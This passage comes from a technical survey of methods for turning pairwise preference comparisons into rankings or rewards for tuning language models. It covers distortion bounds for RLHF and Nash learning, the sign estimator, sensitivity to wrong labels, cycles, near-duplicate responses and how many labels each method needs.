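Borda measures how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another only by how many other responses the annotator ranks between them. Had the two annotators ranked R, B, G instead of R, G, B, Borda would have chosen B by 8 points to 7. The number of responses in between is a more reasonable measure with sixteen varied responses than with three, but it can still mislead. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, Borda did not choose the item with the highest average value.

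### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much a method can lose by using comparisons instead of utilities. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that for some population the method delivers only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

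They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, preferring x to y with probability

σ(η(u(x) − u(y))).

The constant η, which the paper calls β, measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. When η is 10, people choose the response with higher utility 73% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 0.5. The main bounds also assume unlimited comparisons.

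Noise in annotators' choices is useful because it indicates how much they care. Their choices range from almost random when they care little to nearly always the same when they care a lot. Without any noise, Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026).

Even with noise, pairwise comparisons leave out some information about utilities. Suppose η = 10 and 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses a, and the large group chooses against it 52.5% of the time. Together, their choices split 50–50 on every pair of responses, although a has five times the average utility of any other response. A method that uses only these comparisons has to guess, so it will almost never find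 a in a long list.

Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 when each person supplies one comparison. The exact bound is η/2 × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is very close to η/2 for η above 5. Nash learning achieves this bound. The table gives the approximate worst cases for large η when training can move the model freely and when it must stay within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the starting model.

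| Method | Model can move freely | Model must stay close to its start |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF (Borda) | η | At least exponential in η |
| Copeland | η | – |

For Borda, Gölz and colleagues proved only an upper bound on distortion of about η²/4, or 25 when η is 10. Alipour and Goyal lowered this bound to about η, or 10, and proved the same bound for Copeland. Borda and Copeland therefore have nearly the same worst case under this model, so distortion gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

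The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model writes. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the starting model almost never produces. RLHF scores a and b mainly by how they do against c, and a tiny minority that loves b makes it beat c slightly more often than a does. Since the trained model can't move far enough from the starting model to produce c, RLHF favors b over a, even though a has a far higher average utility. Nash learning avoids this by using the comparison between a and b directly. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded.

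Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss disappears when the compared responses come from the starting model. Assuming capped rewards, they find that RLHF's distortion in this case is of order η, within a constant factor of the best possible. Nash learning's worst-case advantage is therefore modest for short lists that developers sample from the model they are about to tune.

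### The sign estimator

Distortion bounds hold for every population. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes an additional assumption about the population, under which its estimator recovers the order of average utilities exactly, given enough data.

The standard Bradley-Terry loss gives the least weight to people with the strongest preferences. When the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices. A 50–50 choice has a variance of 0.25 and a 99–1 choice has a variance of about 0.01, so someone who is nearly always certain gets very little weight.

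The sign estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a count of the comparisons that the scores contradict. On a fixed list where every item has its own score, minimising this count is the same as applying the Kemeny rule, apart from ties. For the five annotators, it therefore ranks the responses B, R, G. Unlike the Kemeny rule, it can also train a reward model that scores new responses.

The extra assumption is symmetry, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then prefers whichever response in a pair has the higher average utility, so following majorities gives the right order. The standard loss can still get the order wrong.

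When gains and losses are asymmetric, both RLHF and the sign estimator can favour an option that makes people worse off on average. Aouad and colleagues criticise RLHF with an example in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. The average effect is negative, but RLHF favours the option because it wins about 51% of noisy comparisons. The sign estimator would favour it for the same reason.

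To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", profiles based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin and treated the average as the true utility function. With 200,000 sampled comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true functions was 63° with the standard loss and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from 12% or 13% to about 8%. An alternative that sorted users into two groups did better than the standard loss but worse than the sign estimator.

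The improvement is more impressive because the personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But one language model supplied all the preferences, and real people may disagree in ways that it doesn't reproduce. The test also compared reward models that had 2,880 features, so it is only indirect evidence about using Kemeny to rank a short list. The method also requires developers to smooth the count before training on it, and its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

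### Populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

None of these methods can use information that isn't in the comparison matrix. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) illustrates the problem with two populations that rank six language models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, and 50% of its people put a first, 30% put b first and 20% put c first.

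In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. The pairwise matrices are identical, so Bradley-Terry, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny return the order a to f for both, and the maximal lottery always picks a. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least.

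Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A ranking meets it if, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in the top k. In the first population, the order a to f fails at k = 3 because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Their algorithm satisfies an approximate version, but it requires a number of comparisons from each user roughly proportional to k, and a record of which answers came from the same person.

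The five annotators are an exception because the matrix determines all of their rankings, provided that each annotator judged every pair consistently. All five prefer R to G, so only three rankings are possible: R, G, B; R, B, G; and B, R, G. Three annotators prefer B to R, so those three ranked B, R, G. Exactly three prefer B to G, so nobody ranked R, B, G, and the other two ranked R, G, B. The same matrix would not determine the rankings if fifteen people had judged one pair each.

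Collecting more information from each annotator can help. Ge and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal how unequally utility is spread. Halpern and colleagues mention two other options, which are asking annotators to pick the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide, since decision time may indicate how strongly they feel.

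Recording which group people belong to can help too. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always picks it. If they cast 49%, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each. Borda ranks model 1 first and model 3 last in both cases.

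Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case win rate across groups. They grouped votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs spread it over four models.

### Answering in proportion to the population

A language model could answer B 60% of the time and R 40% of the time instead of choosing between them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops such a method, called population-proportional alignment. It uses the comparisons to infer the possible population shares and trains the model to reflect them. An adjustable setting moves the model towards the Condorcet winner.

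Pairwise comparisons limit the share of people who can put each item first. Anyone who puts an item first prefers it to every other item, so that share can't exceed the item's lowest win rate. For the five annotators, the limits are 60% for B, 40% for R and 0% for G. These add up to 100%, so B's share must be 60% and R's must be 40%. For the six models, the limits are 60% for a and 40% for each of the others, which both populations satisfy. Proportional methods therefore need assumptions or extra data when the matrix is ambiguous.

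Halpern and colleagues describe a related approach that trains several reward models whose combined votes reproduce the observed win rates. Two models would be enough for the five annotators, one ranking R, G, B with a weight of 40% and the other ranking B, R, G with a weight of 60%. Developers could sample between them, show users both answers, or let users choose.

Proportional answers can lower average utility. If everyone has a favourite and the model picks each response as often as people rank it first, the result is the same as picking a person at random and using their favourite. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of this procedure grows in proportion to the number of items, while the bounds for Borda and Copeland don't depend on that number. Proportional answers also handle noise poorly. If 40% of annotators have a fact wrong, a proportional model will repeat their mistake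 in 40% of its answers.

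## Sensitivity to wrong labels, cycles and near-duplicate responses

Comparisons can be wrong even when all the annotators want the same thing. People click the wrong button, bots vote at random, and some judges favour whichever response appears in a certain position. Responses can also be difficult to rank when every label is correct, for example when half of the responses say nearly the same thing.

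### One wrong label

In the example with five annotators, R beats G by 5 to 0, and B beats both R and G by 3 to 2. If one of the three B-over-R labels flips, R becomes the Condorcet winner, and Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery switch from B to R. If one of the two R-over-B labels flips instead, B overtakes R by 7 wins to 6, and Borda and the Bradley-Terry fit switch from R to B. The table covers every single-label change.

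| Change | Labels of this kind | Borda winner | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over R becomes R over B | 3 | R | R |
| R over B becomes B over R | 2 | B | B |
| B over G becomes G over B | 3 | R | Three-way tie |
| G over B becomes B over G | 2 | R and B tie | B |
| R over G becomes G over R | 5 | R and B tie | B |

Reversing any one of nine of the fifteen labels would end R's outright win under Borda, and reversing any one of six would end B's under Copeland. Five of the nine are the unanimous R-over-G labels, which annotators are probably least likely to get wrong, so the lower count does not clearly favour Copeland. Among the other ten labels, four can change the Borda result and six the Copeland result. Neither rule is robust with margins this thin.

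Wider margins help Copeland more than Borda. Wrong labels can change a Copeland ranking only when enough of them fall on the same pair to overturn its majority, whereas every wrong label moves a win from one response's Borda total to another's.

### Margin of victory

Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, define a winner's margin of victory as the smallest number of comparisons that would have to change for it to stop being a winner. For a losing item, the margin is minus the smallest number of changes that would make it win or tie for first place. Applying this definition to the five annotators gives:

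| Item | Margin under Borda | Margin under Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| G | −3 | −1 |

Under Copeland, a single wrong label is enough to put G in a tie for first place, even though all five annotators prefer R to G.

A useful report would give the voting rule, the margin and the total number of comparisons, such as "R wins under Borda with a margin of 1 out of 15". It should also state the rule for ties. Döring and Peters suggest that a small margin may call for a recount, which here would mean asking about R and B again.

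The margin describes the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. To see how likely random errors are to change the result, developers can estimate the error rate from repeated questions, flip labels at that rate in a simulation, and report how often the same response wins.

Large datasets can have thin margins too. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top model in a Bradley-Terry ranking. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed it in a Chatbot Arena dataset. In MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355. Their search is approximate, so smaller sets may exist.

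In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a leading model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent would. But when comparisons are balanced, the size of an upset doesn't affect the ranking.

### Deliberately corrupted comparisons

Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, tried to repair a comparison matrix after an adversary tampered with it. They collected fifteen responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, had GPT-4 Turbo rank them, and converted the ranking into Bradley-Terry scores. The scores gave a win probability for each of the 105 pairs. They then deleted some of the matrix's entries and added random numbers to others.

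In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats C equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. Their algorithm relies on this pattern, which makes a corrupted entry conflict with many others. It fills in the missing entries, then splits the matrix into a part that follows the pattern and a small number of exceptions, which it treats as corruption.

| Missing pairs | Corrupted pairs | Error in the recovered matrix |
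|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 35% | About 6% |
| 15% | 15% | About 4% |

These averages over five runs show that the algorithm can find random corruption in data that otherwise fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Real preferences may not fit such a model, and the algorithm could then flag sincere disagreement as tampering. For instance, the five annotators' matrix breaks the additive pattern even though it contains no errors.

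The theoretical guarantee doesn't help with short lists. Even in the best case, it allows each response to have at most n/1024 corrupted entries, which is less than one when n is 15. Nguyen and colleagues didn't tune a language model on the repaired data, so the effect of the repair on a model's answers is unknown.

### Where cycles come from

A cycle can arise without any mistakes, as it did among the three annotators in the three-colour example. A single judge can also produce a cycle. Suppose a judge picks whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. If the rankings of the responses on these criteria follow the same pattern as the three annotators' rankings of the colours, the judge's choices form a cycle.

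*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a search for such cycles in published results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The search treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and found at least one cycle among three language models in 51 subjects. Because it tried every set of three measures from a list of six and needed only one cycle per subject, the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that most sets of three models form one.

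Cycles also arise by chance when a judge can't tell responses apart. A judge that compares three responses in pairs by guessing produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation order often decides close comparisons. Four LLM judges compared summaries of similar length for 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt.

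The choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped were much more consistent. Among sets of three summaries where all three pairwise choices stayed the same, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. In some settings, however, fewer than 165 of the 800 sets met this condition. Developers can show each pair in both orders and give each response half a win if the choice changes. Zarei and colleagues also reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect on each criterion.

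Such flips are more common when the judge is unsure. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) covers 27,367 pairs judged in both orders by JEV, a model that attaches a probability to its choice. The choice flipped in 37% of pairs when that probability was below 50%, and in none when it was above 95%. In a separate test where JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, only 639 of the 82,160 possible triples were cycles.

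Even a low rate of cycles can affect many short lists. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but because eight summaries contain 56 triples, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles.

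Gupta and Kumar also tested whether a different ranking method would help. They ranked the eight summarising systems with each method and compared each ranking with a human one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Judge | Win rate, Bradley-Terry and Copeland | Kemeny-type ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
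| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.071. The methods therefore never differed by more than one pair, and the Kemeny-type ranking was better once and worse once. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of method. Win rate and Bradley-Terry had to give the same ranking because the comparisons were balanced.

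### Measuring a judge's consistency

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured two kinds of reliability. One is the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number),

which is 1 for a judge with no cycles and close to 0 for one that guesses on a long list. The other is τ between the rankings from two separate runs. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. If it drew a new random ranking for each run and stuck to it, ζ would be 1 but the two rankings would be unrelated.

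The team used three small open models, versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters each, to judge which of two people had the greater need. The data were three sets of records from homelessness services (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and one set of records of 500 emergency patients. The models compared a random 40% of the pairs in each set. Rank Centrality, an algorithm based on a random walk between items, turned the comparisons into a ranking.

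Consistency (ζ) ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cycles. On the family records, Qwen had a lower ζ than Llama (0.79 versus 0.87) but a higher τ (0.93 versus 0.88). Qwen also had the lowest ζ and the highest τ on the records of young people and emergency patients, though its lead in τ there was only about 0.001. This may be because Qwen made many of the same contradictory choices in both runs.

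Pokharel and colleagues suggest having the judge compare every pair in a small sample first. If ζ is low, collecting more pairs won't remove the contradictions. If ζ is high but τ is low, the ranking probably needs more comparisons. This advice suits their samples of 30 people better than very short lists. With three items there is only one triple, so ζ is either 0 or 1. With four items, ζ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

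They also conclude that the judges' errors don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, because the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the list grew but fell in their Bradley-Terry simulation. This evidence is weak because they made the shorter lists by drawing people at random from the full list, which keeps the share the same on average, whatever causes the cycles. In the simulation, longer lists covered a wider range of quality, which made most comparisons easier and cycles less common.

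In another of their simulations, with 50 items, Borda, Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality were almost equally accurate, though the first two again had to produce the same ranking.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would have a ζ of 1. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

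### What each method does with a cycle

One changed label can create a cycle in the example. If an annotator who prefers B to G clicks G by mistake, G beats B by 3 to 2, B beats R by 3 to 2, and R still beats G by 5 to 0. The table compares this uneven cycle with the three-colour cycle, where every majority is 2 to 1. The table also includes Split Cycle, a rule that Döring and Peters also study. Split Cycle deletes the narrowest majorities in each cycle and chooses the items that no remaining majority defeats.

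| Method | Even cycle | Uneven cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | Equal scores | R, B, G |
| Borda | Three-way tie | R, B, G |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | Three orders tie | B, R, G ties with R, G, B |
| Split Cycle | Three-way tie | R and B tie |
| Maximal lottery | One third each | B 5/7, R 1/7, G 1/7 |

For the uneven cycle, Borda and the Bradley-Terry fit return an ordinary ranking with no sign of a problem. The fit gives R a 64% chance of beating B, although R won only two of their five comparisons. The deterministic majority rules produce ties, which at least alert the developers to the problem.

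The maximal lottery now picks G one time in seven, even though all five annotators prefer R to G. It gives G some probability because G is the only response that beats B. With the correct label, it would always pick B. Randomising may be a fair way to handle a real cycle in people's preferences, but when a wrong label causes the cycle, the lottery will sometimes pick a bad answer.

### Models that allow cycles

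In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) estimate separate log-odds for each pair of items, which allows cycles that a single score per item would rule out. The only strict requirement is that the log-odds of A over B are the negative of those of B over A. To avoid fitting noise, they limit the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the log-odds matrix, which favours matrices that a few underlying patterns can explain.

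They tested the model on match results that it had not seen:

| Dataset | Players | Accuracy of their model | Accuracy of Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's tennis | 723 | 65.2% | 65.8% |

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which one choice of units can counter another, so a player's chances of winning depend heavily on the opponent's style. The tennis result suggests that the extra flexibility does little harm when a single score per player is nearly enough.

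These gains may not carry over to short lists. The model finds patterns across hundreds of players, most pairs of whom have never played each other. Three responses form only three pairs, so developers can look at the results directly. The model also estimates the comparison matrix but does not rank the items. To rank them, Lee and Chen propose averaging each item's estimated strength against the others, which is a form of Borda.

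*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) keeps the pairwise preferences throughout training. The method starts from one response and moves at random to another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one and that the starting model is likely to write. After many moves, the share of time spent on each response stabilises, and these shares become the target for the tuned model. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are nearly transitive, the first step almost matches RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward, and cycles begin to matter at the second step.

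### Copies and other irrelevant responses

Removing G changes the Borda winner from R to B, as the previous sections explained. Adding a copy of G increases R's lead over B from 7–6 to 12–9, because R beats the copy by 5 to 0 and B beats it by 3 to 2. Each further copy adds two wins to the lead.

Adding one copy of G also widens the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores of R and B from 0.31 to 0.76, even though the only new information is that the model wrote a poor answer twice. If R and B were equally likely before training and the penalty constant β is 0.1, R ends up about 2,000 times as likely as B instead of 21 times.

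An extra response helps whichever of R and B beats it by more, so copies of R hurt R. If annotators split evenly between R and a copy, R gains 2.5 wins from each copy while B gains 3. With three copies, B leads R by 15 wins to 14.5.

Developers often sample the whole list from one model, which can produce near-duplicates. If six of eight responses make the same point in slightly different words, each response's Borda total mostly reflects how it compares with that point. The ranking then depends on how often the model repeats itself, though one could defend it as a comparison with the model's typical answer. Developers could also exploit this effect. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers can raise a language model's position on a leaderboard based on average win rates by entering many slightly weaker versions of it.

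Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of an item doesn't change the outcome, apart from which copy wins. Borda isn't independent of clones. Copeland and Kemeny are when there is a Condorcet winner, because that item also beats any copies of the others, but they can fail when there is a cycle. In the uneven cycle above, both rules produce a tie, and adding a copy of G makes R win under both.

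Maximal lotteries always resist exact copies. A copy has the same margins as the original against every other response, so the two can share the original's probability without changing the other responses' probabilities. In the uneven cycle, G and its copy would get 1/14 each, and R and B would keep their shares. Split Cycle also resists copies, as do two older rules, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, apart from some complications with ties.

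Real responses are rarely exact copies. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) therefore require that adding a near-duplicate barely change the rewards, and they prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not meet this requirement. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response is represented as a point in space and weighted by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response on the list. Two near-duplicates then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone.

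One test of the weighted fit used the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward until near-duplicates were added, when those focused on art overtook them. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages with and without the near-duplicates. The test covered only one prompt and used simulated annotators, and the weighted fit relies on similar texts being close together in the chosen space.

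On a short list, developers can apply the same idea by hand. Giving G and its copy half weight each brings the totals for R and B back to 7 and 6. G itself still influences the result and puts R ahead of B.

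## How many comparisons each method needs

Careless mistakes matter less as developers collect more labels. The number of labels they need depends on how close the responses are, and on whether they want to find the response the majority prefers or the one with the highest average utility.

### One pair

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and each label comes from a different person chosen at random. The table shows how often a majority of the labels favours A.

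| Labels | Majority favours A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If people prefer one response to another by 60–40, a majority vote of five labels is only slightly more accurate than a single label. Identifying the preferred response 95% of the time takes about 65 labels at that split, about 270 at 55–45, and about 6,800 at 51–49. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

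Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use a simple bound for this case. If a share p of people prefer A, the majority of Q labels is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2Q(p − ½)²). For a 60–40 split, the bound guarantees 95% accuracy with 150 labels, more than twice as many as necessary. (When they rewrite the bound in terms of the gap between the two items' win rates, they lose a factor of four. The rewritten formula asks for only 38 labels, which would give about 90% accuracy.)

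### Borrowing information from other pairs

A list of K responses has K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 15 for six responses. If the true preference on every pair is 60–40 and developers collect 101 labels per pair, the majority of labels favors the preferred response on all 15 pairs only about 73% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 180 labels per pair, or 2,700 in total. Real lists are usually easier to rank because some responses are clearly better than others. But the Copeland rule depends on which response wins the majority in each pair, so a few close pairs can make its ranking unreliable.

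A Bradley-Terry fit also uses indirect evidence, from how A and B each do against a third response. Suppose all K responses are of similar quality and every pair has n labels. The direct comparison estimates the gap between A and B with a variance of about 4/n. Each indirect comparison through a third response has a variance of about 8/n, and there are K − 2 of these. Combining the direct and indirect evidence gives an estimate about as precise as a direct comparison with K/2 times as many labels, or three times as many with six responses.

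For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, the other four responses lie midway between them in strength, and every pair has 25 labels. A majority vote using only the A–B labels ranks A above B 85% of the time, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the labels does so about 96% of the time. Borda does equally well because it gives the same order as Bradley-Terry when every pair has the same number of labels.

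Indirect evidence can mislead if the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. In a large population with the same proportions as the five annotators, 60% rank B, R, G and 40% rank R, G, B. With 101 labels per pair, the majority favours B over R 98% of the time, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts R above B about 96% of the time because R always beats G. More labels make both results more certain, so the two methods continue to disagree.

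### When no finite fit exists

With very few labels, the Bradley-Terry scores may have no finite values. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games. Widening the gap between the two players' scores always improves the fit, so the best gap is infinite and the predicted chance of winning is 100%.

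Finite Bradley-Terry scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition, due to Ford, as a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

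Four responses with one label per pair have six labels and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible results:

- In 24 results, the labels form a perfect order from best to worst.
- In 8 results, one response beats the other three, which form a cycle.
- In 8 results, three responses form a cycle and all beat the fourth.
- In the remaining 24 results, every response can be reached from every other.

Only the last 24 have a finite fit, so 40 of the 64 do not. The same count for other short lists gives:

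| Responses | Possible results | Results without a finite fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| 4 | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 480 (47%) |
| 6 | 32,768 | 10,448 (32%) |

The percentages are the chances that the fit fails when the judge guesses. The fit fails more often with a better judge, because a perfectly consistent one always produces a perfect order, which never has a finite fit. Adding annotators helps only if they disagree, because a response that everyone prefers to all the others gets an infinite score however many annotators there are.

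Comparing four responses with one label per pair has 64 possible outcomes. Voting rules return a result for all 64, but it may not be reliable. Borda and Copeland give the same ranking, with a tie for first place in 32 of the 64 outcomes. If 60% of people prefer A to each of the other three responses, A wins all three of its comparisons only 22% of the time.

### What regularisation assumes

The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls the scores towards each other. Glickman describes it as adding imaginary comparisons to the data. One option is to give both sides of every pair δ extra wins, where δ can be a fraction. Another is to add a phantom player with a fixed score of zero and give every item ρ wins and ρ losses against it. When the scores are close together, both options work much like a penalty on the squared scores.

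Developers can choose δ by deciding how strongly one win should predict another. If A has beaten B once, with no other data, the first option gives A a probability of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) of winning again, which is 75% when δ is 0.5 and 99% when δ is 1/98. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) instead assumes that, before any data, an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This is equivalent to giving each item one win and one loss against the phantom player.

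All these methods initially assume that the responses are equally good, and with few labels, the strength of that assumption largely determines the scores. Suppose six labels consistently rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D. With δ at 0.5, the fit gives A an 85% chance of beating D. With δ at 0.1, the chance is 99%. The order is the same either way, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores.

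The order stays the same because adding the same number of imaginary comparisons to every pair leaves all pairs with equal totals. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) warns that the choice of constant can also change the order if some pairs have more labels than others. Glickman suggests choosing the constant by testing predictions on comparisons left out of the fit, but notes that a very small dataset may not have enough comparisons for this. Six labels are too few, so developers have to choose the constant by judgment.

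### Counting wins without a model

Shah and Wainwright (2015) prove in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, assuming it reduces the number of labels needed to find the best k items by at most a constant factor compared with counting wins. They call counting wins the Copeland method, but it counts individual wins rather than majorities, so it is a form of Borda.

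In their setting, each of n items has a true score, which is its chance of beating an item drawn at random from the list. Each pair gets r opportunities for a comparison, and each opportunity produces a label with probability p. Let Δ be the gap between the true scores of the kth and (k+1)th items. Counting wins finds the top k items with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴ if

Δ ≥ 8√(log n / (npr)).

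If the gap can be as small as one seventh of that square root, every method fails at least one time in seven in the worst case, even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. (This result requires at least seven items and a minimum number of labels.) The total number of labels needed is therefore on the order of n log n / Δ². If the condition holds for every pair of neighbours in the true ranking, counting wins recovers the full order.

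These formulas show how the requirement grows, but they are a poor guide to how many labels a short list needs. For six items and a gap of 0.1, the condition requires about 1,900 labels per pair and guarantees an error rate below 1 in 78 billion. Replacing the 8 with a 4 still requires about 480 labels per pair and guarantees an error rate of at most 1 in 36. In the earlier example, A and B also differed by about 0.1 in true score, and 25 labels per pair ranked them correctly 96% of the time.

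The guarantee needs no assumptions about the win probabilities because the target is the Borda order itself. It doesn't cover finding a Condorcet winner that Borda ranks second.

Shah and Wainwright also tested the method on small lists. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared distances between cities (16 items), the pitch of piano keys (10 items) and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (8 items). Depending on the task, between 17% and 40% of the answers were wrong. With three to seven labels per pair on average, counting wins was consistently better at finding the top quarter of the items than Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which is a different method from Spectral MLE, might have done better.

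Heckel and colleagues extend the theory to adaptive methods, which use earlier results to decide what to compare next. Assuming a Bradley-Terry model again reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. In simulations with 10 items, their win-counting algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two algorithms that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were very close to 1. When the researchers replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random ones, the other two algorithms often returned the wrong winner, though they were not designed for such data.

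### Repeated comparisons when people differ

Finding the response with the highest average utility can be harder than finding the Borda order. In the earlier example from Gölz and colleagues, 4.8% of people love response a, but choices split 50–50 on every pair. If each person makes only one comparison, no number of comparisons can show that a has the highest average utility.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study ranking when each person compares the same pair several times on the same task. They assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, that the noise level is known, and that repeated answers are independent. If the smallest gap in average utility is Δ, on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats per person are necessary and sufficient. For K items and a fixed error rate, the number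 of people required is on the order of K log K / Δ².

In the example, asking everyone twice doesn't help, because about 26.2% of people choose a both times and the same share reject it both times. When everyone is asked three times, 15.0% choose a every time and 13.8% reject it every time. This difference comes from the small group that loves a, but detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand people.

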